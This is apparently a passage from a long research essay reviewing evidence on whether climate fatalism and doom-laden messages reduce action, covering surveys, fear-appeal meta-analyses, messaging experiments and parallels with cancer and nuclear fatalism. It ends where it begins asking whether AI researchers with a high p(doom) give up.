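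Correcting the doomer figure might work better, because the true figure is more encouraging than what people believe. But public discussion often makes fatalism seem more common than it is. Ipsos announced that fatalism "grips" young people worldwide, although four out of five of them had not said it was too late. A reader who saw only that headline could easily think that most young people had given up.

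## Do people who think it is too late act less?

In surveys, people who say that nothing can stop climate change tend to support fewer climate policies and make less effort in their own lives. The evidence on whether they protest less is mixed. But some of the people these surveys count as fatalists aren't in despair, because they think that warming is natural or that God will take care of it. Few studies have directly examined whether doom affects climate action, and Ross ended the survey of Canadian doomers by calling for research on this question.

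### Two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt

The most detailed evidence comes from two rounds of the Yale and George Mason survey in 2013. In April, researchers asked 674 American adults who thought global warming was happening to say in their own words what, if anything, made them hopeful that it could be reduced, and what made them doubtful. About three in ten skipped each question.

The most common answer about hope was that respondents had none (17%). Others mentioned people making an effort (16%) or growing awareness of the problem (15%). Their doubts were mostly about other people. A quarter said too few people cared or wanted to change, 18% mentioned greed or money, 10% politics and 6% a lack of cooperation between countries. Only 6% said it was too late, while 10% said nature or God was in control.

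The researchers turned these answers into 21 statements and put them to a new national sample in December. They looked for groups of statements that the same people tended to agree with, and found two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt. The last two columns of the table show how strongly each belief was associated with support for six climate policies, such as regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, and with willingness to take 14 political actions, such as signing a petition or writing to an official.

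| Belief | Example | Policy support | Political intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Countries will cooperate to reduce global warming | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| False hope | We needn't worry, because nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late to do anything | −0.25 | −0.29 |

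These numbers are standardised coefficients from 1,310 people. The −0.29 means that among people who hold the other three beliefs equally strongly, those who score one standard deviation higher on fatalistic doubt score 0.29 standard deviations lower on political intentions on average, which is a moderate difference. The four beliefs accounted for 28% of the variation in policy support and 26% of the variation in political intentions, and adjusting for age, gender, education and political ideology made little difference.

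The survey asked how likely people would be to take each political action if someone they liked and respected asked them to. That wording probably led more people to say they would act, and the question measured willingness rather than past action.

People who held constructive doubt, a mild version of the belief that others will not act, were slightly more willing to act and supported more policies. Recent polling on a stronger version of the belief is consistent with this. In Kennedy and Pula's March 2026 survey, most Democrats expected countries to do too little about climate change, but 87% of Democrats supported more American climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). However, activists complain that most people won't act, so their activism may explain their doubt.

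Constructive hope also seemed to be more strongly linked to political intentions among people with more constructive doubt. Among people with an average level of doubt, one standard deviation more hope went with political intentions about 0.15 standard deviations higher. The coefficients imply roughly 0.27 for people whose doubt was one standard deviation above average, and only about 0.03 for people whose doubt was one standard deviation below. The very weak link at low doubt makes sense, since someone who is hopeful and sees little wrong with what others are already doing has no particular reason to write to a senator. However, the researchers tested for this pattern without having predicted it, and they didn't find it for policy support.

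### Who counts as a fatalist?

The fatalistic doubt scale combines "it's already too late" with statements such as "you can't fight Mother Nature". A person who agrees with the second statement may think that humans didn't cause the problem and that it isn't very serious.

Many respondents probably did think something like this. Fatalistic doubt correlated at 0.64 with false hope, which is very high for two attitudes that sound like opposites. Someone who says there is no need to worry because nature will take care of things is not a doomer. In the April survey, conservatives were also more likely than liberals to say it was too late, although American conservatives are generally less worried about the climate.

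The December sample made this more likely, because the researchers excluded only people who were very or extremely sure that global warming wasn't happening, about 12% of the sample. Only 63% had said in April that it was happening, so the December analysis probably still included many people who were unsure or mildly sceptical. The coefficients for fatalistic doubt therefore reflect the responses of both people who think the disaster is unstoppable and people who think there is no disaster.

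Other surveys have the same problem. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, a study of British households, measured environmental attitudes by adding up answers to nine statements. One was that climate change is beyond control and it is too late to do anything about it. Another was that people have greatly exaggerated the environmental crisis. Agreeing with either statement lowered a person's score, so a doomer and a sceptic could get the same score.

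Researchers can separate the two groups by looking at each person's whole pattern of answers. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* did this for people aged 50 and over in England, and classed 11.1% of them as "risk-aware but fatalistic". Another 5.8% dismissed the risk, so among older people in England, fatalists who accept the danger may outnumber those who dismiss it. A good test would compare the fatalists' behaviour with that of people who are equally worried but think action works.

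### Personal behaviour

The largest study, Mayer and Smith's *The influence of fatalistic beliefs about climate change on behavioural change* (2019), used two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. People who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay. Fatalism also altered the link between seeing a danger and responding to it, which Mayer and Smith take to mean that fatalism might stop even concerned people from acting.

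The study used a simple measure of behaviour instead of counting particular actions, such as recycling or buying solar panels, because what people can do depends on where they live. In some of the poorer countries, solar panels may be too expensive or not on sale. This measure makes the countries easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether fatalists had given up large efforts or small ones. People can also easily overstate their willingness to pay.

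*The Psychology of Climate Delay* describes two surveys in which German researchers asked people how much they agreed with each of the twelve arguments for delay in Lamb and colleagues' catalogue. For the second survey, they recruited 966 adults to match the German population. They estimated the emissions from these people's diets by asking how often they consumed things like milk and cheese. They also calculated a "surrender" score by averaging each person's agreement with the doomism statement and the statement that change is impossible. People with higher surrender scores had diets with higher emissions.

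The link is small. Surrender and the other three categories of argument together accounted for only 9% of the variation in dietary emissions. The surrender score is also a rough measure, because people who agreed with one of its two statements often disagreed with the other. A person can think it is physically too late without thinking that democracies are incapable of strong climate policy, or the reverse.

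In the first survey, which covered 403 people, mostly students, surrender had no detectable link with any kind of behaviour. But few respondents were doomers. Average agreement with the doomism statement was 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 6, which left little variation to study.

### Protest and policy support

The second German survey also asked people about collective action over the previous six months, such as joining a protest, and whether they had tried to persuade friends and family to do more. Surrender was unrelated to either after the researchers accounted for the other three categories of argument. However, it was associated with less support for 24 climate policies, from expanding the railways to banning new oil heating.

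This differs from the American result, in which people with more fatalistic doubt had weaker intentions to act politically. The results may differ because the Americans said what they would do if a friend asked them to, whereas the Germans reported what they had done. Most people rarely protest, so there may be little protest for fatalism to reduce. The American scale may also have picked up more people who didn't think there was a problem.

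The German findings are hard to read as evidence about despair, because responses to nine of the twelve arguments, including doomism, measured much the same thing. People who agreed that it was too late also tended to agree that climate policy would hurt the economy, that fossil fuels were part of the solution, and that other countries should go first. Believing that it is too late gives a person no obvious reason to hold those other views. The researchers explain the overlap by saying that all nine arguments help people defend the status quo. A combined score for the nine accounted for 32% of the variation in policy support but less than 1% of the variation in collective action.

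*Delay Means Death*, a study of 1,038 people in Poland and Britain, found that those who agreed more with arguments for delaying climate action had fewer negative feelings about the climate and were more likely to deny that it was changing. We would expect the reverse if most of them were in despair. But the study's measure also included arguments that play down the effects of climate change, and some people who were concerned about the climate agreed with some of the arguments.

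In the United States, Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, wrote 48 survey questions covering the same twelve arguments and put them to a representative sample of 1,580 people. In an article about the results, Kulin and Rhodes (2026), in *The Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial, It's Delay*, single out three arguments as especially closely linked to lower support for government action:

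- Other countries should act first.
- Policy should rely on incentives, without bans or taxes.
- Climate policy is unfair to ordinary people.

Doomism is not among the three. The most influential argument was that other countries should act first, though only about a third of people agreed with it. This is close to the belief that others will not act, but it adds a claim about fairness. Someone who thinks China will do nothing might want the United States to do more to make up for it, while someone who thinks the United States shouldn't have to act until China does will want it to wait. That difference may explain why constructive doubt was associated with more support for climate policy in the 2013 survey, while this argument was associated with less.

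### Fear, dread and helplessness

Fatalism is a belief, but people who worry about doom talk are often thinking of a feeling. A British study published in 2026 asked 418 people how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, including fear, dread, hope and helplessness, and compared their answers with their support for nine climate policies. With the other emotions held constant, people who felt more fear supported the policies more (coefficient 0.20) and people who felt more dread supported them less (−0.24). The researchers suggest that dread may be a very intense kind of fear, and that fear motivates people up to a point and then discourages them.

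This is only thin evidence that alarm helps and doom hurts. Fear and dread overlap a great deal, so small quirks in the data can give them opposite signs when both are included in the same calculation. The researchers also tested ten emotions against three outcomes. Three of those thirty tests were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. All ten emotions and gender together accounted for about 5% of the variation in policy support.

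The people in the study weren't necessarily afraid of climate change. The question was about how they felt in general, and it came at the end of the survey, after each person had read one of eleven climate messages or a neutral alternative.

Helplessness, the closest of the ten emotions to fatalism, didn't predict policy support or effort on a task that the researchers used as a stand-in for real action. People could go through up to eight pages of numbers, ticking those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each finished page paid for a tree. The task was deliberately dull, so that people had to tolerate some boredom to help the environment. The ten emotions together didn't reliably predict how many pages people finished.

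### Fatalism about cancer

Health researchers have studied a more ordinary fatalism, about cancer. Niederdeppe and Levy (2007) analysed a 2003 survey of more than 6,000 American adults, in which just over a quarter agreed that there's not much people can do to lower their chances of getting the disease. Nearly half agreed that almost everything seems to cause it, and about seven in ten said there were so many recommendations that it was hard to know which to follow. People who held these beliefs were generally less likely to exercise every week or eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day, and more likely to smoke.

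Only the first of these beliefs is fatalism in the strict sense. The belief that almost everything causes cancer is closer to rational fatalism, because if there are hundreds of causes, avoiding one may seem hardly worth the trouble. That reasoning is badly wrong for smoking, which causes a large share of cancer deaths. People who can't tell which recommendations to follow may be confused rather than resigned.

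In one way, cancer is a better test of fatalism than climate change. Almost nobody thinks cancer is harmless, so someone who says nothing can prevent it is unlikely to be a sceptic. The link between fatalism and doing less therefore seems to exist even where scepticism can't explain it. But smokers have an obvious reason to tell themselves that everything causes cancer, and a single survey can't show whether they believed it before they started smoking.

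A person can also reduce their own risk of cancer without anyone else's help. In this respect, we can learn more from cancer fatalism about whether people will change their diets than about whether they will campaign for a treaty.

### Activists and survivalists

Nuclear war is more like an AI catastrophe, because it could kill enormous numbers of people and an ordinary person can reduce the risk only by influencing governments. Tyler and McGraw (1983) studied antinuclear activists, who were trying to prevent a war, and survivalists, who were preparing to live through one. Both groups had taken the threat seriously enough to act on it.

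Susan Fiske, a social psychologist, reviewed this and other research in 1987. Activists thought that people could prevent a nuclear war, while survivalists tended to think that people couldn't but that a prepared person might survive one. The survivalists were fatalists about the war, but they did a great deal to prepare for it. Their fatalism seems to have directed their effort towards shelters and tinned food, much as Bendell's directs his towards preparing for collapse.

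Campaigners should worry when people protect themselves instead of pressing for change. If everyone who feared nuclear war had built a shelter instead of joining a campaign, governments would have felt no pressure from them to disarm. Researchers who asked only whether people were "doing something about nuclear war" could not have told the shelter builders from the campaigners.

Fiske also found that most ordinary people were neither activists nor survivalists. They rarely thought about nuclear war and did nothing about it, although large majorities favoured a freeze, an agreement by the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Despair is a poor explanation for their inaction, since they thought about the subject so little.

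The campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze grew into one of the largest protest movements in American history. Up to a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that voted on one. Campaigners had spent years describing in detail what a nuclear war would do to American cities, and whatever effect this had on individuals, it didn't prevent a mass movement.

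We can't conclude that the frightening talk created the movement, because a new arms race and hostility between the superpowers gave people reasons to protest at the same time. The freeze was also a demand that anyone could understand and two governments could agree to. People might have reacted differently to equally frightening talk without such a demand.

### Protesters who have lost hope

If losing hope always stopped people from acting, every protester would be hopeful. Surveys of protesters show that many are not.

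During the Global Climate Strike of September 2019, researchers surveyed marchers in 13 cities in Europe, Australia and the United States. They picked people by a fixed rule, such as every tenth person, so that interviewers wouldn't just approach those who looked friendly. *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement* (de Moor, 2022) reports the answers of 2,344 marchers. About 43% said they felt hopeful that policies could address climate change, 33% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 25% said they did not feel hopeful. Yet 91% saw their participation as a way to put pressure on politicians.

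The marchers were more positive about a broader statement, that even if things look bleak they don't lose hope that we can deal with climate change. Some 56% agreed and 13% disagreed, so perhaps one marcher in eight had lost hope in this wider sense and marched anyway.

Marchers who were less hopeful about policies were also more likely to say that governments should put at least as much effort into protecting people from floods, droughts and fires as into cutting emissions. The odds of giving this answer fell by about 9% with each additional point of hope on the five-point scale, so they were about a third lower for the most hopeful marchers than for the least hopeful. But only 2% of marchers overall wanted governments to put protection ahead of cutting emissions.

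Interviews at an earlier climate march in the United States suggest some reasons why people without hope join in. Some said they had no hope but felt a duty to act. Others had felt hopeless until they arrived and saw how many people had come. Taking part made this second group hopeful, contrary to the usual account that people need hope before they will act.

A survey of marchers shows that people can feel hopeless and still protest, but it leaves out those who stayed home because they had lost hope. To find out whether hopelessness makes protest less likely, researchers would have to compare marchers with similar people who didn't march.

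Most people who stay home from climate protests are probably not fatalists. In *Hope and Fear*, a survey of college students in Northern California, 86% agreed that collective action would help combat climate change or environmental damage, but only 25% reported joining climate protests. Far more, 72%, reported avoiding certain products. At least 61% of the students therefore believed in collective action but did not join protests. Even if every doubter had been persuaded and had joined a protest, protesters would still have been a minority.

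### Does fatalism cause people to do less?

Inaction may cause the fatalism, as when someone who finds it hard to give up meat decides that it is too late for their diet to matter. If persuaded otherwise, that person may just look for another excuse. The German results fit this explanation fairly well, because people who agreed that it was too late tended to agree with several other reasons for not acting. Researchers could test it by surveying the same people repeatedly to see whether they became fatalists before or after they stopped trying.

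Distrust of government could also produce both fatalism and inaction. A person who thinks that politicians are corrupt may say that nobody will ever stop climate change, and may oppose a carbon tax because they expect the government to waste the money. Making this person more optimistic about the science wouldn't change their mind about the tax. Adjusting for political ideology, as the American researchers did, doesn't rule out this explanation, because people of every ideology can distrust the government.

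Counting sceptics who say it is too late as fatalists makes fatalists as a group look less willing to act, even if despair has no effect on anyone. Future surveys could avoid this by first asking whether people think climate change is serious and caused by humans, then comparing fatalists and non-fatalists among those who say yes.

None of this shows that fatalism is harmless. Salomon and colleagues assigned articles to readers at random, so excuses, distrust and scepticism can't explain why those who read the discouraging article had weaker intentions to save energy. But that article was only about what individuals can achieve. We would need a similar experiment on the belief that it is too late for anyone to act to find out whether doomism itself reduces policy support.

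In *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered plans for an experiment that may help answer this question. They intend to give information to a representative sample of Americans and study what participants believe about the long-term future, including the effects of climate change. But a bleak message can make people more fatalistic, more frightened and more suspicious of its author all at once. If support for climate policy then falls, even in a well-run experiment, the researchers will still have to work out which of these changes caused it.

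## Do messages of doom make people give up?

Psychologists have run hundreds of randomised experiments with frightening messages about health, and a smaller number with messages about climate change. On average, frightening messages move people slightly towards doing what the messages recommend. But hardly any of the messages tested claim that nothing can be done about the threat, which is what makes a message doomist.

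People can believe that a threat is serious without believing that nothing can be done about it, and vice versa. A doctor may tell one patient that a tumour is deadly but operable, and another that the ringing in their ears is harmless but incurable. In climate messages, "we are heading for three degrees of warming" is bad news about the threat, while "it is too late for emissions cuts to help" concerns what people can do about it.

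### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes fail. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes the model as starting with people's judgment of the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how susceptible they are to it. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore the warning. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

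When people face a threat, they try to control the danger if they think they can protect themselves, and their fear if they don't. Health researchers still rely on this distinction, for example in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of interactive stories about excessive drinking.

Suppose a film about lung cancer terrifies a smoker. If she thinks that she could quit and that quitting would help, she may throw away her cigarettes. If she has failed to quit six times, she may switch off the film, decide that doctors exaggerate, or get angry with whoever made it. These reactions make her feel better without making her safer. The model therefore implies that a scarier film would help the first kind of smoker and could make the second kind harder to reach.

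This is the best theoretical support for Mann's claim that overstating the danger paralyses people. But people can control their fear without becoming fatalists. A smoker who decides that doctors exaggerate has stopped believing in the threat, which makes her more like a climate denier. She would be a fatalist if she decided that she would get cancer whatever she did. She keeps smoking in either case, so a researcher who only counts cigarettes can't tell which belief the film produced.

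### Do frightening health messages backfire?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Researchers have argued about fear appeals for decades. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considers them ineffective. Earlier reviews of the evidence found positive effects, no effects or harmful ones, depending on which studies and outcomes the reviewers included.

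The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 127 articles, which reported on 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, a neutral one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, people who received the frightening messages scored 0.29 standard deviations higher in the direction the messages recommended (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This is a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had received the frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time. In the 71 samples where researchers also measured fear, the messages raised it by a full standard deviation, much more than they changed what people thought or did.

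Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the claim that a frightening message backfires unless it also tells people that the recommended action works or that they can do it. The evidence didn't support this, but it did support the weaker claim that messages without such a statement have less effect. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

In some individual experiments, the frightening message seems to have backfired. In an experiment on seeking help for bulimia, a frightening message had an effect of −0.60 without an efficacy statement (among 22 people) and 1.40 with one (among another 22). In a much larger experiment on smokers, by Wong and Cappella (2009), the effects were −0.01 without an efficacy statement and 0.81 with one. But in an experiment on exercise, a frightening message had an effect of 1.42 alone and −0.11 with a statement that people would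 find it easy to start exercising. Experiments with 20 or 40 people often produce extreme results by chance, so it helps to combine them.

Beyond a certain point, though, more fear may not make a message more effective. In 21 samples, researchers compared at least three levels of fear, and the most frightening message did about as well as the moderately frightening one (a difference of −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide enough that very frightening messages could also be somewhat better or worse than moderate ones.

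These results count against the idea that fear itself paralyses people, but they are less informative about doomism. The researchers sorted messages by whether they included an efficacy statement, and messages without one usually just omit the subject. Readers of a lung cancer leaflet that doesn't mention quitting still know that smokers can quit. A leaflet saying that quitting won't help would be a different kind of message, and the review didn't compare messages of that kind with the rest.

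Most of the experiments were also about personal health, where one person's action can do a lot of good. Participants were 23 years old on average, and two-thirds of them were women, who responded more strongly than men. Fear appeals worked better for things people only have to do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for things they have to keep doing. So we would expect fear to be better at getting people to sign a petition than at getting them to campaign for ten years.

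Intentions are also much easier to measure than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people did what the message recommended. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without frightening content. The frightening content made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

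### Dire warnings and good news about the climate

Critics of climate doom often cite an experiment by Feinberg and Willer (2011). They gave 97 Berkeley students an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, such as new technology. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they strongly believed that the world is just.

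In a second experiment, with 45 people, Feinberg and Willer had half of them unscramble sentences about justice prevailing, to strengthen their belief in a just world. Everyone then watched frightening videos about global warming. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice were afterwards more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions than the others.

The explanation is that a disaster that kills innocent children doesn't fit with a just world, and some people find it easier to doubt the disaster than to doubt that the world is just. In Witte's model, they control their fear by rejecting the message. So the experiments offer some evidence that dire warnings can backfire by making people doubt that warming is real, but doomers don't doubt this. Both samples were small. The two endings in the first experiment also differed in whether they mentioned solutions, so it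 can't separate the effect of gloom from the effect of offering no solutions.

Hornsey and Fielding (2016) found that good news can backfire too. People who read optimistic news about progress on carbon emissions felt better than those who read pessimistic news, but were less motivated to help reduce emissions. They also saw climate change as less of a risk and were less distressed by it, and distress seems to have been part of what motivated the people who read pessimistic news.

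This is consistent with the advice to give people hope, because only some good news raises people's efficacy beliefs. It has to suggest that effort pays off, as in "Protests like this one got the law passed." A message like "Emissions have stopped rising" suggests instead that the problem is getting smaller, perhaps without the reader's help. That can make people complacent, much like the false hope that nature will take care of things.

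### More sharing, fewer trees

The biggest test of a gloomy climate message, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), took place in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. Researchers around the world proposed ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, and the organisers chose eleven. They randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the eleven presented scientific facts about the impacts of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style meant to cause negative emotions.

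The gloomy message had different effects on different outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|
| Willingness to share climate information on social media | Up 12.1%, the largest increase of the eleven |
| Support for climate policies | No harm on average, but lower support among people who doubted climate change |
| Pages finished on a dull task that paid for trees | Fewer |

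Taken alone, the first row supports Franzen, who expected bleak news to make people act, and the last row supports Mann. Vlasceanu and colleagues offer several explanations for why one message could produce both results.

The simplest explanation is that the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so people may have run out of patience. The tree-planting task was the same eight pages of number-checking as in the British study of emotions, and it always came at the end of a survey that people expected to take about 15 minutes. When the researchers adjusted for time, several of the other messages appeared to increase planting, though some still reduced it. That analysis was exploratory, and the time people spend on a message may also reflect how interested they are in the subject.

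Messages that weren't gloomy also reduced tree planting. One asked people to write to a child about what they were doing to leave behind a healthy planet, and it raised support for climate policies more than any other message (by 2.6%). Another invited people to join in and work together. Neither seems likely to have caused despair.

The researchers also consider helplessness. Someone who has just read about collapsing harvests and flooded cities may feel that eight trees are pointless but that other people ought to know what is happening. This would explain both results, because sharing takes a few seconds and might influence others, while checking numbers is tedious and produces a fixed, tiny benefit. It would also mean that the message put people off a small action without making them give up on the problem. But the study doesn't show whether people felt this way.

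A third possibility is that sharing made people feel they had already done their part. The researchers think this is unlikely, because people who were willing to share planted more trees, whichever message they had seen. This doesn't rule it out, since keen environmentalists would do more of both even if sharing somewhat reduced their motivation to plant.

The tree task was also better at detecting harm than benefit. In the control group, 53% of people finished all eight pages. A message could have reduced the effort of people who would have finished anyway, but it couldn't have increased it.

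The drop in policy support among doubters probably has little to do with despair either. These people started out with low to moderate belief in climate change, and someone who doubts the threat isn't likely to conclude that it is unstoppable. They may have thought that the researchers were trying to manipulate them. In a 2016 doctoral thesis, Tim Scharks similarly found that frightening climate messages provoked resistance among right-leaning Americans and reduced their support for climate policy.

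Whether the gloomy message discouraged action therefore depends on which action and who was taking it. Sharing a post is also a fairly weak measure of political action. The post was about eating less meat and dairy, and the sharing result excludes the roughly one-third of participants who didn't use social media.

### Do worse forecasts change support for climate policy?

If bad news about warming motivates or paralyses people, worse news should have a bigger effect. Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) tested this in Spain in *The limits of alarm*. In April 2024, they showed 3,019 people one of six forecasts for 2100, chosen at random and each with a graph. The mildest was about 1.5 degrees of warming, with 15% more extreme weather events and "some effect" on the economy and health. The worst was about 4 degrees, with 200% more extreme weather events and irreversible, catastrophic effects.

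People then rated, from 0 to 10, their support for state spending on renewable energy plants, electric car subsidies or energy-efficient buildings, and their willingness to pay more tax for it. Each person rated two of the three policies. The forecasts made no detectable difference to either rating. People who expected 4 degrees were about as supportive as people who expected 1.5, and left-wing and right-wing people responded in much the same way.

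In May and June 2025, the researchers tried again with 3,997 people. Everyone saw the same forecast of 2.5 degrees, but some also read about a particular danger, such as floods like those in Valencia or heatwaves above 40°C. Mentioning torrential rain, floods or heatwaves had no detectable effect. Mentioning wildfires or droughts did, but in opposite directions, which suggests that these effects were due to chance.

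Frightening forecasts neither increased nor reduced support for climate policy, so these results don't support either side. But the forecasts were short and abstract, the date was far away, and many people in Spain already supported renewable energy. The first experiment could also have missed a small effect, because about 330 people saw each forecast for each policy.

The forecasts were frightening, but they didn't present the scenario as inevitable. The tax question was how willing people were to pay to "avoid the climate scenario described", which implied that they could still avoid it. An alarmed person would accept that and a fatalist wouldn't, so the experiment can't show how people respond when they think the worst scenario is coming regardless.

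An American experiment comes closer, at least as its researchers describe it. They surveyed a nationally representative 1,760 people about the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that provided $369 billion to fight climate change. Some people first read that climate change was happening faster than feared and might soon outpace our ability to adapt, and that humans were causing a mass extinction. The researchers called this message fatalistic. People also read a description of the law, which for some mentioned that President Biden had signed it and leading Democrats had worked for it.

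Political independents who read the gloomy message supported the law less. The researchers didn't report a similar drop among Democrats or Republicans. Mentioning Biden and the Democrats also lowered support among independents and Republicans.

This is evidence that gloomy language can reduce support for a climate law. But the message was alarming rather than fatalistic. Saying that something "may soon" outpace our ability to adapt implies that it hasn't yet, and people were then told that the law could help cut American emissions by 40% from 2005 levels by the end of the decade. The drop also appeared in only one of three political groups, so it could be a fluke.

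Even if the drop is real, independents may have had reasons other than despair. Some may have found the message overdramatic and trusted the rest of the survey less. Others may have decided that a disaster on this scale needed something much bigger than tax credits and heat pumps. The survey included a statement about whether the law did enough, but the researchers ignored the answers because they thought its double negative had confused people. So we can't tell whether the independents wanted to do more or less about climate change.

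### What happens when people learn that scientists don't expect collapse?

In October 2025, Bilén and colleagues registered an experiment on information that might counter a sense of doom. In the middle-of-the-road scenario that climate researchers commonly use, climate impacts worsen, but the population is larger and income per person is higher by 2100. Many Americans may think that scientists instead expect society to collapse this century. The researchers planned to tell one group about the impacts alone and another about both the impacts and the expected growth, and to compare each with a control group of the same size.

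They measured support for "moderate" measures, such as labelling or a modest carbon tax, and for "more extreme" ones, such as a large carbon tax or a ban on fossil fuels. They applied the same distinction to personal behaviour and protest. People also chose whether to keep a cash bonus or use it to reduce carbon emissions, which should be harder to fake than a stated intention.

| Information | People per group | Predicted effect on moderate measures | Predicted effect on more extreme measures |
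|---|---|---|---|
| Climate impacts alone | 2,000 | More support | No change |
| Climate impacts plus economic and population growth | 3,000 | More support | Less support |

These predictions are nearly the opposite of what the charge against doomism implies. If believing in collapse made people give up, correcting that belief should increase their support for strong measures. Bilén and colleagues predicted that the correction would reduce support, presumably because people who think civilisation is at stake are more willing to accept drastic policies. With groups this large, the experiment should usually detect a difference of about four percentage points from the control group.

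The team surveyed more than 10,000 American adults in November and December 2025. *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support*, a set of slides by Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues, presents "very preliminary insights" from about 6,000 of them. The slides compare people with different beliefs but don't report whether the information changed anyone's mind, so the experiment isn't yet evidence for or against either side. The registration gives an end date of January 2027.

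The slides also define "doomers" unusually. In this study, a doomer is someone who thinks scientists project worsening climate impacts and a large fall in income per person, world population or both by 2100. This is a mistaken belief about scientific forecasts. A person could think that scientists expect a collapse but disagree with them, expect a much smaller population because families are having fewer children, or expect a collapse but think it is still preventable. None of these people is a fatalist. Someone who knows the forecasts but thinks it is too late to change the outcome would not count as a doomer.

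The researchers write that people who see collapse as inevitable "may endorse extreme policy responses or disengage entirely", and that little is known about which they do. They also cite a survey finding that about 60% of people in high-income countries think climate change is likely to cause human extinction "if nothing is done". That belief is conditional, so most of these people could be alarmed rather than resigned.

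### Has anyone tested the message that nothing can be done?

Sorting the climate experiments by what they tell people makes the gap obvious.

| What people read, saw or imagined | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Climate change is terrible or getting worse | Seven: Feinberg and Willer; Hornsey and Fielding; Vlasceanu and colleagues; Rodon and colleagues; Bilén and colleagues; the experiment on the Inflation Reduction Act; and one by Sinclair and colleagues |
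| Your own actions make almost no difference | One: Salomon and colleagues |
| People are psychologically unable to deal with it | One: *Wired to fail?* |
| It is too late for anyone to do anything | None |

The seventh study in the first row is *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, by Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025). The colleagues include Michael Mann, who in 2017 had made the kind of claim the study helped test. They randomly assigned 7,624 Americans to a control group or to one of 17 exercises. In two of these, 754 people imagined themselves or a fictional character living in a bad future. In two others, people imagined a good future brought about by climate action. But the bad future was one that could result from failing to deal with climate change, so even the gloomiest exercise implied that people could prevent it.

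The HIV and COVID-19 experiments changed people's estimates of how contagious a virus was, but no one in them was told that precautions were useless, so they don't fill the gap either.

Readers of Salomon and colleagues' discouraging article had weaker intentions to save energy than readers of the encouraging one, but supported climate policies just as much. A fully doomist article might reduce policy support too, because people who come to believe that nothing would make a difference have no climate reason to support any policy.

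*Wired to fail?* describes an experiment, planned for spring 2026, that is closer to what the critics have in mind. It concerns the popular idea that people naturally fail to act on climate change because evolution has left them unable to respond to distant and abstract threats. The researchers suspect that this explanation could be self-fulfilling. Participants will read either a text promoting the idea, a text about successful climate campaigns or something unrelated, then answer questions about fatalism, collective efficacy, policy support and what they intend to do.

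This design could show whether a discouraging message makes people more fatalistic and whether it makes them less willing to act. The abstract, for a conference in August 2026, gives no results. The message is about human nature rather than physics, so the study tests the belief that others will not act. In the 2013 American survey, people with more constructive doubt about others were slightly more willing to act, so the discouraging text may not discourage anyone.

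Researchers may have avoided the fully doomist message because it is false that it's too late to limit climate change, and many don't want to tell people something false. Vlasceanu and colleagues ruled out deception from the start. But a researcher could avoid the problem by giving people a real essay that makes the claim, naming its author, and explaining afterwards why most climate scientists disagree. To separate the effects of threat and futility, a study could give everyone the same description of the damage, followed by an argument that people can still limit it, an argument that they can't, or no argument.

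Until someone does this, the best evidence about political action comes from a message that did the reverse. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) ran an online experiment with about 6,000 people. Learning about the Inflation Reduction Act changed how responsive people thought the government was to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations. Watching a short fictional story about campaigners, set loosely against the background of the law, changed it by 0.5 standard deviations. The story also increased the number of people looking for information about climate marches by 54% and donations to lobbying organisations by 19%.

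People do more when a story persuades them that campaigning works, and some donate money as well as saying they intend to act. Page and colleagues think that both beliefs and emotions may have played a role. If much of this effect came from beliefs about whether campaigning works, a convincing story about campaigners who achieve nothing could plausibly reduce donations. The reduction might be less than 19%, because people who already expect the government to ignore them have little confidence to lose.

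## Do AI researchers and campaigners with a high p(doom) give up?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are among the best-known people predicting that AI will kill everyone, and neither has given up. They used to look for ways to make extremely capable AI safe, and now they campaign to stop anyone from building it. But some people around them report losing heart, and those who left quietly are hard to count.

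### "Death with Dignity"

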